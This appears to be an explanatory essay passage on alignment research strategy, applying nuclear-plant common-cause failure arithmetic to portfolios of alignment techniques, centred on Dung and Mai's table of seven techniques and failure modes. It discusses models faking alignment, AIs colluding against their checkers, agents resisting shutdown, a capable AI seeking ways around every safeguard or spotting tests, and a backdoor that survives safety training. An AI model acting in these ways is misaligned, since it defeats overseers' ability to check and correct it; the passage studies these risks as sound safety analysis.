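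In one scenario, a single AI system becomes so much cheaper and more capable, so quickly, that its owner gains a decisive advantage. The completion date matters most here, so a project building a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it needs 100 more days. In another scenario, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and cost and performance decide which designs spread. In the third, powerful factions scheme against each other for almost ten years. The faction with the cleverest AI advisers wins, and their cost matters much less.

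Kokotajlo compares three approaches. Value learning, which trains advanced AI to have human values, looks slow to get right but competitive on performance and cost, so it suits the gradual scenario, where developers have time. Iterated distillation and amplification looks quicker but more expensive and less capable. That is only a minor problem in the sudden scenario, because the first project to get close could probably attract enough investment to cover the extra cost. Impact regularisation, which designs AI systems to avoid large effects on the world, could compete in the gradual scenario but would do very badly in the conflict between factions, because a leader's adviser must have an effect to be useful.

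Kokotajlo calls these judgements "mere hot takes", and he didn't choose the scenarios for being the most likely, so the individual ratings deserve little weight. The method is still sound. An evaluator can estimate each agenda's chance of surviving competition in each scenario, multiply it by the agenda's chance of getting that far in the same scenario, and weight the results by how likely the scenarios are. This is better than using a single survival figure for all agendas, because a slow but capable method and a quick but expensive one would fail in different scenarios.

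The length of the contest also affects how much a small tax matters. Kokotajlo notes that at least one unaligned system will probably gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that aligned ones won't. He thinks this advantage could be small, in which case it matters only if competition is extremely intense. Given enough time, however, small differences in cost and performance outweigh luck. If unaligned systems grow 2% faster each year, their size relative to aligned ones increases by a factor of only 1.2 in ten years but by a factor of 7 in a hundred. A very short race is also dangerous, because it leaves too little time to align anything. Kokotajlo therefore suggests hoping for something in between, where arriving early matters but doesn't decide everything.

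## Seven alignment techniques with overlapping failure modes

A large funder backs many agendas at once, so she needs to know how likely it is that at least one of them works. That depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them share the same weaknesses. Backup equipment in nuclear plants can also fail for shared reasons, and the arithmetic engineers use to estimate that risk applies to agendas too.

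### Two pumps

Suppose a power plant has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But the same crew may have serviced both badly, or a flood may reach both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

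Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause of such failures into two parts. The root cause is what goes wrong, such as a maintenance error. The coupling factor is whatever the components have in common that lets one root cause affect them all, such as the same crew, software or room. Engineers can therefore reduce common-cause failures by making errors rarer or by making the components less alike.

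The most widely used way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each pump fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β) × q)² + β × q

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011. Although only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, losing both pumps is about 11 times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently.

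Almost all of the 0.0011 comes from the common cause, so adding a third identical pump would lower it only to about 0.0010. Reducing β to 1%, perhaps by buying the second pump from another manufacturer and using a different crew, would lower it to 0.0002. In this model, a common cause always disables every component, which is too pessimistic if some would survive.

### Ten agendas that need the same condition

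Now suppose, with invented numbers, that several alignment agendas all need a condition that has a 0.3 chance of holding, such as developers accepting some extra cost for safety. If the condition holds, each agenda has a 0.5 chance of succeeding, independently of the others. If it doesn't hold, they all fail.

Each agenda has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of success. For n agendas,

P(at least one succeeds) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

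Someone who knew only that each agenda had a 0.15 chance, and treated them as independent, would calculate 1 − 0.85ⁿ instead.

| Number of agendas | Correct probability of at least one success | Probability if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 10 | just under 0.30 | 0.80 |

The mistake is small for two agendas and very large for ten. Adding agendas can't raise the total chance of success above 0.3, because they all fail when the condition fails. The condition accounts for 0.7 of each agenda's 0.85 chance of failure, so the beta factor is about 82%, compared with 10% for the pumps.

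A shared link does not affect the ranking of two agendas, as with T and E, but it caps what any number of them can achieve together. Once a funder has backed ten agendas that need the link to hold, raising the probability that it holds by one percentage point is worth almost 70 times as much as funding an eleventh.

Correlation between the agendas' failures makes it less likely that at least one agenda will succeed, whereas correlation between the six stages in the election forecast made Trump more likely to pass them all.

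### The seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They looked at techniques that change how developers train or design a system, and left out others, such as monitoring a system after training. Three of the seven have come up already: RLHF, debate, and iterated amplification (the same method as iterated distillation and amplification). The other four are:

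- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human judgements in RLHF with those of an AI system that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them.
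- Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a system that explains observations and answers questions, stating how uncertain it is, but has no goals of its own and takes no actions.

The seven failure modes are:

- Tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of safety.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models develop a strong tendency early in training to pretend to be aligned.
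- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people using them to check one another.
- Emergent misalignment: training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other areas.
- Evaluation: judging whether a task was done well is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model learns something dangerous from its alignment training, such as behaving well only in situations like those it trained on.

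The table gives Dung and Mai's answers to whether each condition could defeat each technique.

| Technique | Tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
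| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

They reached each answer by reasoning about how the technique works, with support from earlier research where they could find it. For example, they judged that collusion couldn't make RLHF fail because the feedback comes directly from people and no small group controls it. In RLAIF, by contrast, the model in training and the model judging it might collude. Debate still works when a model is deceptive, because formal results suggest that an honest debater can expose a dishonest one. But it may fail when models are extremely capable, since a human judge might follow a debate between superintelligent systems no better than a gorilla could follow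 one between people.

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap most, with the same six failure modes, and RLHF shares five of the six. Dung and Mai attribute this to all three techniques relying on the standard way of building language models, in which a model learns most of its abilities from huge amounts of text before alignment training. This shared reliance also explains why all three are easy to adopt. Representation engineering and Scientist AI overlap least, with no failure mode in common.

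Generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques, so Dung and Mai consider it one of the field's most pressing research problems. In a portfolio of those six, it would act much like the 0.3 condition in the example.

### Argued, not measured

No one has measured these overlaps. Dung and Mai ran no experiments and estimated no failure rates, and they describe their analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain". A "yes" means only that a technique could plausibly fail in that condition, so two techniques with a "yes" in the same column could have failure probabilities of 2% and 90%.

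Some of the answers in the table are also debatable given the paper's own reasoning. In their discussion, Dung and Mai say that deception or collusion could arise among the AIs working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification, but in their table they mark amplification as free of both. Counting both would give it four failure modes instead of two. In the discussion, they also call capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, because goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, but in the table they mark it as unclear.

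Two techniques can also share a label but fail for different reasons. RLHF has a "yes" for capability because people can't judge work far beyond their own ability, however gradually AI reaches that level. Weak-to-strong generalisation has a "yes" because a sudden jump could leave today's model too weak to supervise the next one. If AI became superhuman in small steps, RLHF might fail while weak-to-strong generalisation kept working. The two would therefore probably fail together less often than the capability column suggests.

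Unlike the other columns, the tax column concerns whether anyone uses a technique rather than whether it works. This matters for the combination that Dung and Mai find most promising, debate with representation engineering. In principle, each covers most of the other's weaknesses, and only generalisation clearly threatens both. But debate might be expensive, and a developer who skipped it for that reason would have only representation engineering, which deception can defeat. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model, either.

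### Choosing a different agenda over a better one

A lower-ranked agenda can add more to a portfolio than a second agenda of the same kind as the best one. Suppose a funder already backs an agenda that needs a condition with a 0.3 chance of holding and succeeds half the time when it holds, for a 0.15 chance overall. She could add another agenda of the same kind, also with a 0.15 chance of success, or one that has only a 0.10 chance but doesn't depend on the condition and fails independently of the first.

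The similar agenda helps only if the condition holds, the original fails and it succeeds, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. The different agenda helps whenever it succeeds and the original fails, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085. So the different agenda is the better addition even though it ranks lower on its own, as long as its chance of success is above about 0.088.

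The advantage grows with the size of the portfolio. If the funder already backs ten agendas that need the condition, another one adds about 0.00015, while the different agenda adds 0.07. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that researchers should often prioritise a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

The argument for diversity is easy to abuse, because anyone can describe a weak agenda as different. An agenda with a 0.01 chance of success adds at most 0.01 to the chance that at least one agenda succeeds, however unusual it is. The argument is strongest when a funder has already funded many similar projects and can name a condition that would make all those projects fail but not the new one.

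Agendas in a portfolio don't have to work together in one system, which makes it easier to diversify. Scientist AI would need a new training method and perhaps a new architecture, so developers might not be able to combine it with RLHF. They could still keep it in reserve in case the standard approach runs into problems. Dung and Mai cite methods for building agents that don't resist being shut down, which would be valuable if today's training turned out to produce agents that resist. A reserve method is useful only if it is ready in time and people recognise that they need it.

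### Partial overlap still leaves room for improvement

Adding safeguards still improves safety when their failures overlap. Even if 10% of pump failures have a common cause, two pumps are about nine times safer than one. Bridge builders and computer security engineers also get safety by combining imperfect protections.

Dung and Mai illustrate the two extremes with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Most real cases probably lie in between. If half of each technique's failures have a common cause, the beta-factor model gives a probability of 0.05 that all ten fail together, which is half the risk of using one technique. Two techniques would already reduce the risk to 0.0525. Someone who expects a lot of overlap therefore has reason to add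 a second technique, but shouldn't expect the next eight to help much unless they differ from the first two.

Overlap may be worse in AI than in pumps because a capable AI system with bad goals might deliberately look for a way around every safeguard at once. Its intentions would then be the common cause of the failures. Defenders of layering reply that the system may not know which safeguards it faces, and that trying to find out could set off an alarm. Safeguards that limit what a system can do also leave it less able to defeat the others. This defense seems right for systems only slightly more capable than the people overseeing them. It is less reassuring for much more capable ones, and it depends on people responding to the alarm.

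### How to measure the overlap

Engineers estimate β from expert judgement, checklists or records of real failures. One checklist, in the international safety standard IEC 61508, has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training, and gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores look somewhat arbitrary. Dung and Mai's table is an earlier step than such a checklist, since it identifies possible common causes without weighting them.

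The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of common-cause failures at commercial nuclear plants. *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Rasmuson and Stockton) examines the database's pump failures from 1980 to 2000, and *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) revises the estimates with data up to 2020.

AI researchers have started to collect similar data on language models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each only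 with models from other developers so that copying within a company couldn't explain it. These results matter for techniques such as RLAIF, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model in training won't correct them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models whose failures partly overlapped. The best model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. A portfolio of alignment agendas has a similar problem, because having at least one that works is enough only if developers can tell which one it is.

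None of this measures whether alignment techniques fail together, though one experiment that Dung and Mai cite comes closer. Hubinger and colleagues gave a language model a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against attempts to provoke bad behaviour could all fail to remove it, even when combined. This is a real common-cause failure, but one case isn't enough to estimate how common such failures are.

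Researchers could get a better estimate by applying each technique separately to copies of the same model and testing all the copies in the same dangerous situations. Suppose two techniques each failed 1,000 of 10,000 tests. If the failures were independent, we would expect both to fail in about 100 tests. If both failed in 525, the beta-factor model would put the common-cause share at about 50%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for pairs of models. Among cases where at least one model is wrong, it calculates how often both give the same wrong answer and compares that rate with a baseline estimated from other models.

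The researchers should then repeat the tests with both techniques applied to one model, since techniques can interfere with each other. For instance, Dung and Mai worry that training a model with representation engineering could teach it to deceive more effectively, which might make its deception harder for a human judge to catch.

The tests would have to vary the suspected shared causes of failure. If every test used today's models in familiar situations, two techniques could look independent and still fail together after a jump in capability. Researchers could partly check this by using a weaker model to supervise a much stronger one, and by planting deceptive tendencies of different strengths before alignment training. The results would be least reliable for deception that arises naturally in a highly capable model, because such a model might recognise the test and behave well under every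 technique.
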